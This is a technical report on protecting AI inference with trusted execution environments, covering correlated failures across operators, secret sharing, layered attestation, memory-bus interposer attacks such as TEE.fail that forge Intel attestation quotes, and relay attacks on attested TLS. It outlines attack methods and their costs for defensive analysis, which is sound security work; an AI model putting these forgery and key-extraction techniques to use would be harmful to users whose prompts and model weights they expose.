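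If a user requires all five operators to agree, one bad operator can block every answer. Accepting the majority's answer avoids this, and an attacker then needs to control three of the five, which has a 0.026% chance of happening. Under either rule, honest operators have to produce identical answers, so they must remove the randomness with which language models usually choose tokens. Using five operators instead of one also weakens secrecy, because it raises the chance of a leak from 3% to 14.1%.

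A secret can get the same protection as a checked answer if no single operator holds all of it. Secret sharing splits a key into shares that reveal nothing until someone combines enough of them. If a key is split among five operators and recovery takes all five shares, a thief has to compromise every operator, but losing any one share makes the key unrecoverable.

### Failures with a shared cause

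The very small numbers come from multiplying the operators' risks, which is valid only if the operators fail independently. Suppose instead that all five use processors from one maker, whose signing root fails 1% of the time and takes all five down with it. The chance that all five fail is then:

`0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03⁵ ≈ 1%`

Adding a sixth or a sixtieth operator can't bring this below 1%.

| What the attacker needs | Independent operators | With a shared root that fails 1% of the time |
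|---|---|---|
| Any one of five, to read a secret they all hold | 14.1% | 15.0% |
| Three of five, to outvote the honest ones | 0.026% | 1.03% |
| All five, to give a unanimous false answer | 0.0000024% | 1.0% |

The shared root barely changes the chance of a leak, but it makes a unanimous false answer about 400,000 times as likely. So anyone who claims that an attacker must defeat several parts at once has to show that the parts don't share a weakness.

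Chips from different makers do share a weakness. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces two attacks from 2025 to the deterministic memory encryption in current TEEs, which always gives the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address under the same key. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a memory interposer for less than 50 euros that worked on both Intel and AMD servers. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

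The makers look more independent against software attacks. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews published attacks and finds that different TEEs have had different flaws. Many attacks on Intel's SGX exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them. Attacks on AMD's SEV exploited its memory encryption and its attestation. Using two makers may therefore add protection against an intruder in the host, but not against someone with physical access to the hardware.

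The operator can also be a shared cause of failure. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a Google design that divides trust between the chip maker and everyone else involved in running the platform. Its privacy claims hold as long as either side remains sound. With invented, independent risks of 2% for the maker and 5% for the rest, the chance of a breach would be 0.1%, compared with 6.9% if either failure were enough.

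This works against an operator who attacks through software, because the operator must still defeat the chip. It can fail against a physical attack. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, notes that the company running the hypervisor in a cloud usually also houses the hardware. AMD's model treats that company as untrusted in the first role and trusted in the second. If the company fits an interposer, the same misconduct also defeats the chip, so the two obstacles are no longer separate.

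### Splitting a key between makers

Accepting proofs from either of two hardware makers makes forgery easier than requiring proofs from both. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes TEEs as a safeguard for academic integrity and recommends supporting both Intel and AMD. If an attacker compromised one maker's supply chain, it argues, proofs from the other maker's hardware would remain valid. That protects honest researchers, but a journal that accepts proofs from either maker gives a forger two chances. If each maker had an independent 2% risk of compromise (an invented figure), a forger could succeed 4.0% of the time against a journal that accepts either proof and 0.04% of the time against one that requires both.

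The messaging service Signal requires an attacker to defeat three systems. Signal's users can lose their message history if they lose their phones, so they need a backup of their secret key that Signal itself can't read. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, describe Signal's solution, SVR3. It splits the material needed to recover a key among three groups of servers:

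- Intel SGX enclaves in Microsoft's cloud
- AMD SEV-SNP machines in Google's cloud
- Nitro enclaves in Amazon's cloud

To recover the key, the user's phone checks the attestations of all three groups and sends each a request derived from the user's PIN. The phone combines the replies, so no server ever holds the whole key. The servers delete their material after a fixed number of guesses. An attacker who has compromised two groups still has to guess the PIN through the third within the permitted number of attempts.

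The system costs only $0.0025 per user per year, and recovery takes 365 milliseconds. Its main drawback is that recovery fails if any of the three groups is unavailable. Signal can accept this because most users still have the key on their phones and can make a new backup if a group fails.

Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to find and exploit flaws in all three systems within the time it takes to discover a flaw and replace the affected enclaves. Fast patching makes this assumption safer, but flaws that nobody can patch weaken it, and the interposer attacks exploit two of the three systems. An attacker would still need access to servers in Microsoft's and Google's buildings, and would also have to defeat Amazon's system, which relies on Amazon for protection rather than on memory encryption.

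The three groups still share one possible cause of failure, because Signal writes the software for all of them and for the phone. Dauterman and Fang (2022) ask in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* how a single organisation can distribute trust. Signal publishes the code, and phones check what the servers are running, but a malicious phone app could send the recovered key to someone else.

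A model owner could similarly split the key to a model's weights among three key servers, each on a different kind of hardware. A thief who broke into one or two of them would learn nothing about the key. But the inference node has to collect all the shares and assemble the key to decrypt the weights. From then on, a failure in any part of that node can expose the weights, and the chance of a leak follows the first formula again. The key servers also share a weakness before that point, because all three would check the same node's evidence, and a forged Intel quote that passed one server's check could pass all three.

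TeeDAO, a system by Xu and colleagues, divides secrets among a changing committee of servers with different TEEs. The servers replace the shares from time to time, so a thief can't combine shares stolen before a replacement with shares stolen after it. The servers can also use secure multi-party computation to calculate with the shares directly, without assembling the secret.

TeeDAO assumes that each type of TEE needs its own exploit and that an attacker never breaks more than t of the 3t + 1 TEEs at once. The prototype used Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, a TEE from the Chinese company Hygon. SGX and TDX share Intel's signing root, which weakens the first assumption. The second assumption is hard to meet with only three types of TEE. Xu and colleagues' large test cluster had 61 servers, so it could tolerate 20 compromised ones. However the operator distributes three types among 61 servers,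 at least one type runs on 21 or more. If each server holds one share, a flaw that affects every machine of that type gives an attacker enough shares to rebuild the secret. The operator would need at least four types to avoid this.

Calculating with shares is also slow. Servers can add shared numbers on their own, but must exchange several rounds of messages to multiply them, and a language model multiplies at every layer for every token. Xu and colleagues report that TeeDAO adds less than 18% overhead, but this is relative to ordinary multi-party computation, not an unprotected program. For large models, the practical choice is still to bring the prompt and the weights together in readable form on one node.

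### Pairing a TEE with a TPM

*CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combines two roots of trust in the same server: the processor's TEE and a TPM, the component that records and signs start-up measurements. The TEE is a "black box" that users can't control directly, while the TPM offers them key storage and other functions. The two take measurements independently, but one report goes inside the other before the final signature, so an operator can't combine reports from different machines. On an AMD server, the joint report took 19 milliseconds, compared with 25 for two separate ones.

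How much the second root adds depends on what the attacker wants to change. In the prototype, both roots recorded the virtual machine's firmware, kernel and initial files, so an attacker has to falsify both records to hide a change to one of these. Only the TPM side recorded the host's software and the programs that started later, so there is no second record to check those measurements against.

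Pairing a TPM with a TEE strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality. An attacker must compromise both components to hide an altered kernel, but can steal the virtual machine's keys by compromising either one, because the TPM creates and stores the keys and sends them to the TEE. If, for illustration, each component had an independent 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker could hide an altered kernel would be 0.04%, and the chance that one could steal a key would be about 4%.

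The roots aren't fully independent either. CCxTrust can use a separate TPM chip or a software TPM that runs inside a confidential virtual machine. The software TPM depends on the TEE, so an attacker who breaks the TEE gets both. The Owner Certificate Authority also certifies both roots. Once a server has registered, verifiers can rely on this authority's certificate without checking AMD's whole chain. Shang and colleagues present this as a way for users to control their own trust, but anyone who stole the authority's signing key could certify both a fake TEE and a fake TPM.

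The paper includes a formal proof that the protocol issues correct certificates and tokens. But the proof assumes the participants are honest, and the threat model assumes that both the TEE and the TPM chip work, and excludes side channels. The proof therefore supports the claim that an attacker can't splice reports, but it doesn't show which guarantees still hold if one root of trust fails.

Shen and Qin (2026), who also co-wrote CCxTrust, showed that this could happen. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, they extracted the root seed from AMD's Milan processors, the generation that the CCxTrust prototype used. AMD derives a chip's attestation keys from this seed, so anyone who has it can forge a valid report for any firmware version. The attack needs control of the host's software but no physical access, so it falls within SEV-SNP's threat model.

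If an attacker forged the AMD report, CCxTrust's joint report would depend on the TPM alone. That is better than having no second root, since the TPM might still reveal altered host software. But the TPM releases keys to a virtual machine after checking the machine's evidence, so a forged report might be enough to get them. TPMs also have flaws. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, an attack on TPM attestation that needs no physical access, as a reason not to add a TPM to a TEE design.

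### What the order of measurements can prove

The formulas treat failures as random, but an attacker can choose what to corrupt and when, and can repair it before anyone checks. Research on layered attestation, in which deeper parts of a system measure the parts above them, accounts for this.

Coker and colleagues proposed five principles for attestation in 2011. Evidence should be fresh, comprehensive and explicit in meaning. The system under examination should control who sees the evidence, and the mechanism that produces it should be trustworthy. The principles don't specify the order in which a system should take its measurements.

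Copland, a language for specifying attestations, lets designers write that order down. Its main operators request a measurement, sign the result, or ask another component to do either. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) explains that designers can nest these requests to any depth, which lets a chain of trust cross from one component to another. A simplified check of a processor and a GPU could look like this:

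`@cpu [tdx vm driver -> !] -<- @vm [@gpu [root gpu firmware -> !]]`

In the part before `-<-`, which has to finish first, the processor's TDX module measures the driver in the virtual machine, and the processor signs the result (`!`). The virtual machine then queries the GPU, whose own root of trust measures the GPU's firmware and signs that result.

Moving the last `!` outside the inner brackets would make the check much weaker. The virtual machine, rather than the GPU, would sign the GPU's result, so a hijacked virtual machine could alter the result before signing it. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) gives algorithms that find every opportunity for such tampering in a Copland specification, and a procedure that rewrites the specification to leave as few of them as possible. The definitions and results were checked with the proof assistant Coq.

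*Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) shows why the order of measurement matters. Suppose a company requires laptops to pass a virus scan before they join its network. The virus checker scans the system, and a deeper component measures the virus checker. If the scan comes first, an attacker who corrupted the checker months ago can have it report a clean system, then restore it before the deeper component measures it. Measuring the checker first forces the attacker to corrupt it in the short gap before the scan, or to corrupt something deeper.

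Rowe proves this as a general result. Suppose a system measures itself from the bottom up and every result looks good, although one component is corrupt. Then the attacker must have done one of two things:

- **Recent corruption:** the attacker corrupted something that the component's measurement relies on, after the system had measured that thing.
- **Deep corruption:** the attacker corrupted something further down.

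Designers can use this result to focus their defences on shortening the gaps and hardening the lower layers. But the result depends on assumptions that a GPU node only partly meets.

| Rowe's assumption | Does a GPU node meet it? |
|---|---|
| Every measurement traces back to one honest root | No. The processor and the GPU have separate roots, and both must be honest |
| The system measures deeper parts first | Mostly. Each chip measures its firmware as it starts, and the processor's chain can cover the GPU driver before the driver contacts the GPU |
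| An honest measurer always notices corruption | No. A hash taken when a program loads can't reveal a later hijacking |
| Each component records its results in its own register | No. On TDX, many layers share four registers |
| The attacker can't sign attestations | Only while the signing keys stay secret |

With two roots, Rowe's result applies to each chain separately but not to the link between them, which depends on the driver. A designer could treat the two roots as one, but the combined root would be honest only if both were. Its risk would follow the formula for leaks, so adding a second manufacturer would make the assumption of an honest root harder to satisfy.

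Without run-time measurements, the guarantee that any corruption must be "recent" is weaker. Rowe's attacker has only the short time between two measurements to corrupt a component. If a node measures its software only at start-up, that window stays open for as long as the node runs. On a node that has been running for three months, a "recent" corruption could be three months old.

Shared registers are a smaller concern. Rowe shows that a corrupt component can fill a shared register with results for measurements that never took place. Measured boot limits this during start-up, so the risk mainly applies to entries that programs add later.

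Depth is reassuring only if deeper parts are harder to corrupt. In Rowe's example, the measurer is outside the virtual machine, so an attacker must break out of that machine to reach it. The keys that sign attestations are among the deepest parts of a node, but TEE.fail and Shen and Qin's attack both exposed such keys. Someone who steals one can forge evidence without corrupting the node.

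## What do cheap attacks on the memory bus do to the whole node?

A server's main memory chips sit outside the processor's package. They plug into slots on the circuit board, and all data moving between them and the processor crosses wires called the memory bus. Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, insert a device called an interposer into this bus and exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. TEE.fail also let the attackers pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation without attacking a GPU.

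### Why server processors encrypt memory deterministically

Intel first built SGX for PCs, where it protected memory with a tree of counters. Each write to a block of memory changed the block's counter, which also changed the encryption. Further counters protected the first ones, and the processor kept the top level on the chip, out of an attacker's reach. If an attacker copied a block and put the old copy back later, the counters no longer matched and the processor detected the swap.

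In a replay, an attacker puts old data back in memory. Suppose a server allows ten guesses at a PIN and keeps the count in memory. An attacker who can restore the ciphertext for a count of zero can keep guessing indefinitely without decrypting anything.

The tree was too slow and too large for servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first released by Intel in 2021) explains that the processor needed extra memory accesses to fetch the levels of the tree, and that the tree itself used up memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel wanted to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Each additional level multiplied the protected memory by eight, so this 2,048-fold increase would have taken four more levels. Intel removed the tree instead, leaving only the small delay from encryption.

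Intel's server processors now encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which combines the data with a key and the memory address. Both this encryption and AMD's are deterministic, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes.

A toy version shows what this gives away. Suppose the processor encrypts a one-digit value as follows and keeps the last two digits of the result:

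`ciphertext = 37 × data + 11 × address + key`

The key is 20. A hospital's program stores one patient's test result at a time at address 4, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The last column shows a version that also adds 29 times the write number, as a simple stand-in for the old counters.

| Patient | Result | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 64 | 93 |
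| 2 | 0 | 64 | 22 |
| 3 | 1 | 01 | 88 |
| 4 | 0 | 64 | 80 |
| 5 | 1 | 01 | 46 |

Someone who watches the bus without knowing the key can see from the third column that patients 1, 2 and 4 have the same result. If the observer also knows that patient 1 tested negative, they can work out all five results. The last column has no repeated values to compare.

Real memory blocks are larger, and most of their contents don't repeat so neatly. The method works best on data with few possible values, and a program handling a cryptographic key can produce such data. According to Intel (2025), the WireTap researchers built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to the data they encrypted.

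Intel acknowledged the trade-off in its 2021 paper, which says that the new scheme protects against software attacks as the old one did, but provides no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access. The paper does list confidentiality against such attackers, but a footnote limits the claim to an adversary who sees the ciphertext only once, "not while the system is changing the data". The claim therefore doesn't cover an interposer on a running server, which can capture the ciphertext repeatedly.

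Intel made a different trade-off for the links between processors in multiprocessor servers. Johnson and colleagues describe these links as using counters, integrity checks and replay protection, so protected data gets stronger encryption on its way to another processor than on its way to memory.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack, then worked with a colleague from the company Synkhronix to extend it to newer memory as TEE.fail. A second group, at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, developed Battering RAM.

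| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Target | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Observes traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Observes traffic |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | A key that signs SGX attestations | Access to protected memory | Intel's provisioning certification key; a program's signing keys on AMD |

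*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap took less than 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its programs in SGX enclaves. They then received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

Battering RAM interferes with memory instead of only observing it. It makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, which is called aliasing. Software outside the protected area can then reach memory that the processor's access checks are meant to block. Intel says the attack gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory.

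SecurityWeek reports that the same researchers had used aliasing a year earlier in BadRAM, which broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment. AMD and Intel responded with software fixes. But a start-up check for aliases can't find one that appears later, and Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM evades such checks.

TEE.fail matters most for AI inference. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the two earlier attacks worked only on DDR4, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory in current servers with TDX. The Intel machines the researchers attacked had the status "UpToDate", so they were not missing any patches.

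The attack's price also changed the assessment of who could carry out such an attack. Chuang and colleagues contrast their cost with an earlier figure of about $170,000, which they attribute to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019). The new figure covers equipment but not the months of expert work that went into the attack, though later attackers don't have to repeat that research. A thief with one valid signing key can use it against many victims, so the cost per victim can be far below $1,000.

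The researchers needed to modify the server's operating system as well as have physical access to it. The machine's operator can do both, but a technician with a few minutes beside the machine might not be able to modify the operating system.

### What the attack obtained on AMD

On AMD's newest processors, based on Zen 5, a feature called Ciphertext Hiding stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory. AMD introduced it after earlier attacks in which host software compared ciphertexts. It doesn't hide ciphertexts on the memory bus, so the attackers could still read them with the interposer.

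Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine with Ciphertext Hiding switched on. The library's code was "constant-time", meaning that it takes equally long whatever the secret key is. This protects the key from an attacker who times the code, but not from one who can compare memory contents.

These keys belonged to a program in the virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system. Sakurai gives SGX and TDX as examples of TEEs that keep their attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them. On AMD, a separate security processor signs the attestation reports. TEE.fail therefore had a narrower result on AMD, exposing a victim's own secrets but not demonstrating that AMD attestations could be forged. This doesn't make AMD's attestation safe in general, since Shen and Qin extracted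 the root seed from an older AMD generation in 2026 using software alone.

### From one stolen key to a false node

On Intel, the stolen provisioning key let Chuang and colleagues sign any quote they liked. They produced a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. With the key, an ordinary program on any processor could sign quotes without a TEE.

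They then attacked GPU attestation in dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs in TDX virtual machines. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, a programming notebook host and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running with no TEE protection.

The GPU was a genuine NVIDIA device, its signed report about itself was true, and the researchers stole no NVIDIA key. But they falsely presented the GPU as part of their own machine. A user relies on the measured software in the confidential virtual machine to rule that out, and the researchers had no confidential virtual machine, only a forged quote describing one.

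For the same reason, NVIDIA couldn't have prevented the result by fixing its firmware. Any working GPU in confidential mode could have supplied the report. A fresh random number wouldn't have helped either, because the GPU on the other computer could include it in a new report.

A composite check on such a false node would go as follows:

| Check | Result | What it really shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the TDX quote | Pass | The attacker has a key that Intel certified |
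| Software measurements | Pass | The attacker copied the expected values |
| Patch status | "UpToDate" | The machine that lost the key had every patch |
| Signatures on the GPU report | Pass | A genuine GPU exists somewhere |
| Hash that binds the GPU report to the quote | Pass | The attacker calculated the hash |
| Public key for the user's prompt | Accepted | The attacker holds the matching private key |

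The experiments demonstrated the forged quote, its status and the borrowed report. The last two rows follow from how a composite check works. Both values are in the quote's data field, which a forger fills in along with the rest of the quote. A stronger binding between processor and GPU therefore doesn't help if it depends on the processor's signature.

A hospital that relied on this verdict would encrypt a patient's record for the attacker, and a key server that did so would release the key to a model's weights. The attacker could also change the answers. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as writing, "We can read your data and even provide you with incorrect output."

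Attackers can also steal secrets directly from a running program without breaking attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a Secret Network enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. They didn't need the server's provisioning key, so better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have stopped them. An inference node keeps similar secrets in processor memory, such as the private key that decrypts users' prompts.

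None of the three attacks read the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA leaves that memory unencrypted, but it is inside the GPU's package and has no slots for an interposer. The CPU's memory has therefore proved easier to attack, even though it is encrypted.

### The makers' replies

Intel declined to treat WireTap and Battering RAM as flaws in its products and doesn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, because it regards such attacks as outside what AES-XTS can protect against. It cites the 2021 paper as proof that it said so then, and it kept this position after TEE.fail. Intel's claim about the paper is fair, but a customer would have had to read a footnote to learn how little confidentiality the scheme offers against someone with an interposer.

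AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it doesn't plan any mitigations.

These replies leave a hole in NVIDIA's design, which relies on the processor's maker to keep interposers on the memory bus from leaking data.

Intel offers one technical measure, an optional mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check to memory. Intel recommends it against attacks that use aliasing, such as Battering RAM. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. But Intel describes Battering RAM, in its reply to Chuang and colleagues, as specific to the third generation, which doesn't have the mode. So the mode may stop a future version of the attack, but it doesn't protect the machines on which researchers demonstrated it.

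The mode probably won't stop TEE.fail either, because an integrity check detects altered data and TEE.fail alters nothing on the bus. Intel recommends the mode only as a defense against aliasing.

### Prospects for a repair

Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. The encryption engine is a circuit, so a fix requires new chips, and existing servers will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use. The researchers recommend software countermeasures in the meantime, but The Hacker News reports that these are likely to be expensive.

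Returning to counters would solve the problem in principle. Sakurai notes that the PC version of SGX resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel discontinued that version, partly for performance reasons. In September 2026, Sakurai wrote that waiting for a hardware fix was unrealistic. Chuang and colleagues say that more research is needed on how to encrypt large memories without giving up the old guarantees.

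A fix would also have to prevent replay, in which an attacker puts old data back into memory. The company Fortanix has told Intel about a potential attack that does this with an interposer. The old counter tree existed to prevent replay, and hiding repeated values would not be enough to stop it.

The memory bus carries addresses unencrypted, so even perfect encryption of the data would not hide them. Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that an observer can use these addresses to track which parts of memory a program accesses. The addresses reveal less than the data would, and the processor's caches hide part of the access pattern because only requests that miss the cache reach the bus. But TDXRay showed that a pattern of accesses can be enough to reveal a prompt.

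A more radical approach gives the memory chips their own security functions. *YAVIN* (2026) describes such a design for devices outside data centres whose memory does some of the computing. The processor and memory each have a TEE, and they authenticate the messages they exchange over an untrusted bus. The design would add the memory's maker to the trusted computing base. It is a research proposal that operators cannot install in an inference server.

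### Can guards make up for the weakness?

In effect, the makers rely on the data centre to keep attackers away from the bus. This is reasonable against most attackers when the server is in a large cloud company's building. When TEE.fail was published, The Hacker News reported no evidence that it had been used outside research, but a forged quote looks like a real one, so victims might not know they had been attacked.

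The argument is weaker against people who are authorized to be in the building. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server's circuit board, and says that an attacker with such access could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes interposer attacks as "loud" because several people would have to know about them. Both can be true, since the machine may hold no record of the attack even though a colleague or a camera might have seen somebody open it. The risk of being seen is a weaker deterrent if the person who would investigate the attack also ordered it.

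Guards don't help when the operator owns the hardware and keeps it at home or in a private server room. Manifold Labs faces this problem with its anonymous machine owners. Blockchain networks that admitted anyone with a valid attestation had the same problem and reacted quickly. According to the essay, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had further controls on who could run a server or added them.

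Guards also protect only the servers in the building they guard. A key stolen elsewhere can still sign quotes for a node that is supposedly in a guarded building, so the guards help a user only if the user can tell which machine is answering.

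## Can a client know which machine is answering, and who holds it?

By itself, a valid quote is evidence only that genuine hardware is running particular code, and only while the signing keys stay secret. A quote can also show that the user's own connection ends inside that hardware, depending on what its data field contains. To show that whoever holds the hardware can be trusted, somebody who knows where the machine is has to sign a separate statement.

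A hospital that checks only the first claim could send a patient's record to a genuine server in an attacker's garage, or to an attacker's laptop that relays a genuine server's quote.

### Attested TLS

Most programs protect their connections with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the client and the server first exchange Diffie-Hellman shares and use them to calculate the same secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt the data. The server then sends a certificate containing a public key and uses the matching private key to sign the exchange so far, including both shares. The signature shows that the certificate's owner also sent the server's share.

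Attested TLS adds a quote. Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on confidential data, puts the quote inside the certificate. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain that the client sends a nonce for each connection and the program in the confidential virtual machine creates a new key pair. The program then requests a quote with this value in its data field:

`quote data = hash(server's public key, nonce)`

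If the client calculates the same hash, it can confirm that a genuine TEE attested to this public key after the client's request. It still can't confirm that the TEE calculated the secret that encrypts the connection, because only the signature links that secret to the public key, and anyone who has the private key can make that signature.

### How a relay attack works

In a relay attack, the client checks one machine and encrypts to another. A toy version of Diffie-Hellman shows how this happens. Each party chooses a private number, raises 5 to that power, divides the result by 23 and sends the remainder as its share.

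| Party | Private number | Share | Secret it would have in common with the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 6 | 8 | |
| Genuine node | 13 | 21 | 18 |
| Attacker | 15 | 19 | 2 |

Suppose the attacker controls the network path and has obtained the node's private TLS key.

1. The client sends its share, 8, and a nonce. The attacker forwards them to the genuine node.
2. The node returns its share, 21, and a certificate containing a valid quote.
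3. The attacker passes on the certificate but replaces the share with its own, 19, and signs the exchange with the node's private key.
4. The client finds the right hardware, code, nonce and public key. It encrypts its prompt with keys derived from 2, which the attacker also knows.

Every statement in the quote is true. If the quote had also covered a value derived from the node's secret, 18, the client would have noticed that its own secret was different.

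In a diversion attack, the client connects directly to a genuine TEE running the right code, but on a different machine from the one it wanted. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) studies this problem in protocols that send attestation evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. In these protocols, the client learns what the server is running but loses TLS's usual check of the server's identity. Sardar (2025) lists two cases, in which the client is diverted to a machine in another data centre or to one in the same data centre. The first is more dangerous if the new machine's owner can attach an interposer to its memory.

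### Seven ways to bind a quote to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested whether any common binding prevents relay attacks. The security conference ESORICS accepted their paper for its September 2026 meeting. They modelled attestation during the TLS handshake in ProVerif, a tool that treats the cryptography as sound and searches for sequences of messages that break a stated property. The property was roughly this:

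`if the client accepts evidence in a session with secret x, and the server issued that evidence in a session with secret y, then x = y`

The tests covered three levels of binding. Level 1 ties the evidence to the Diffie-Hellman secret, level 2 to the key that protects the client's last handshake message, and level 3 to the key that protects the client's data. Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1.

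The table lists the seven bindings and their users, which are taken from the July 2026 slides and a later account, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). An early exporter is a value that TLS derives from the client's first message.

| Contents of the quote's data field | Used by |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, at first |
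| Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium test project, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

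According to Miladinovic and colleagues, none of the seven analysed bindings reached even level 1. An early exporter adds little because an attacker who relays the client's first message can see everything in it.

If the quote contains only the TLS nonce, an attacker on the network path can forward the nonce to a genuine machine and return its evidence without stealing a key. If the quote contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key from inside the TEE.

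That key can leak without physical access. A bug in the program might expose it, an outside system that supplied it might keep a copy, or weak random numbers might make it predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They don't show that this flaw has exposed a TLS key in any real service.

The relay attack matters most when an attacker can extract one key from a TEE and nothing else, because that key is enough to read and alter the whole conversation. An attacker who can extract a key may also be able to extract the prompt, so the relay attack isn't always the biggest problem. Cocos AI creates a new key for each connection, so the attacker has to obtain or predict it before the client's handshake times out.

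### What CVE-2026-33697 covers

The official entry for the vulnerability, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, is narrower than the research and names only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10, based on a highly complex attack that requires local access and some privileges.

Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing, but their comparison with BadRAM, which has a severity score of only 5.3, is poor evidence for this. TEE.fail can forge the attestation quotes on which attested TLS depends, yet it has no score because the chip makers consider physical attacks out of scope.

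Their tally of 14 published advisories also needs careful reading, because three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw and the most severe entry concerns a different problem, in which Edgeless Systems' software failed to detect some substituted program images. The tally still suggests that the code is immature. In August, for example, Cocos AI disclosed that its client could accept evidence from AMD machines even when the evidence's data field was empty. Such evidence isn't bound to any connection, so an attacker presumably wouldn't need a stolen key.

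The suppliers responded in different ways:

| System | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Conceded the gap in February; published one advisory in March and two in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium test project | Declared vulnerable on 17 July; code archived on 22 July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory on relay attacks in July |
| Privasys | Published advisories and moved to attestation after the handshake in September |
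| Meta's Private Processing | No acknowledgement in the researchers' timeline |

Sardar and colleagues consider both Contrast and Meta's service still vulnerable. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without finding the relay attack. Miladinovic and colleagues, who write for Cocos AI, say that review didn't use formal methods.

They also partly defend their own design, arguing that an attacker has to both break the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the connection, which is more than many attackers can do. But they accept that a system shouldn't rely on one assumption, and they plan to adopt a fix that Sardar and colleagues proposed. The fix changes the message in which the server signs the handshake, and it reaches level 2.

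Miladinovic and colleagues expect level 2 to stop relay attacks, but Sardar and colleagues say it is insufficient, because the client hasn't yet authenticated the server at that point and because a different key protects the data. Evidence inside the handshake can hardly reach level 3, since the data key also depends on messages the server sends after the certificate.

### Attestation after the handshake

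The alternative is to finish the ordinary handshake and then exchange evidence over the encrypted connection before sending any secrets. The evidence can cover values from the completed session, and the two sides can repeat the attestation later without reconnecting. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft and the confidential computing platform SCONE as users of this approach.

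An extra exchange adds little time compared with the attestation itself. Sardar reports measurements by Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, in which a TDX machine took a median of 1,020 milliseconds to set up the connection and send its evidence, and checking that evidence took another 340 milliseconds. A connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. Yaroslav Rosomakho, a co-chair of the IETF group working on the problem, pointed out that the extra exchange would matter more between continents.

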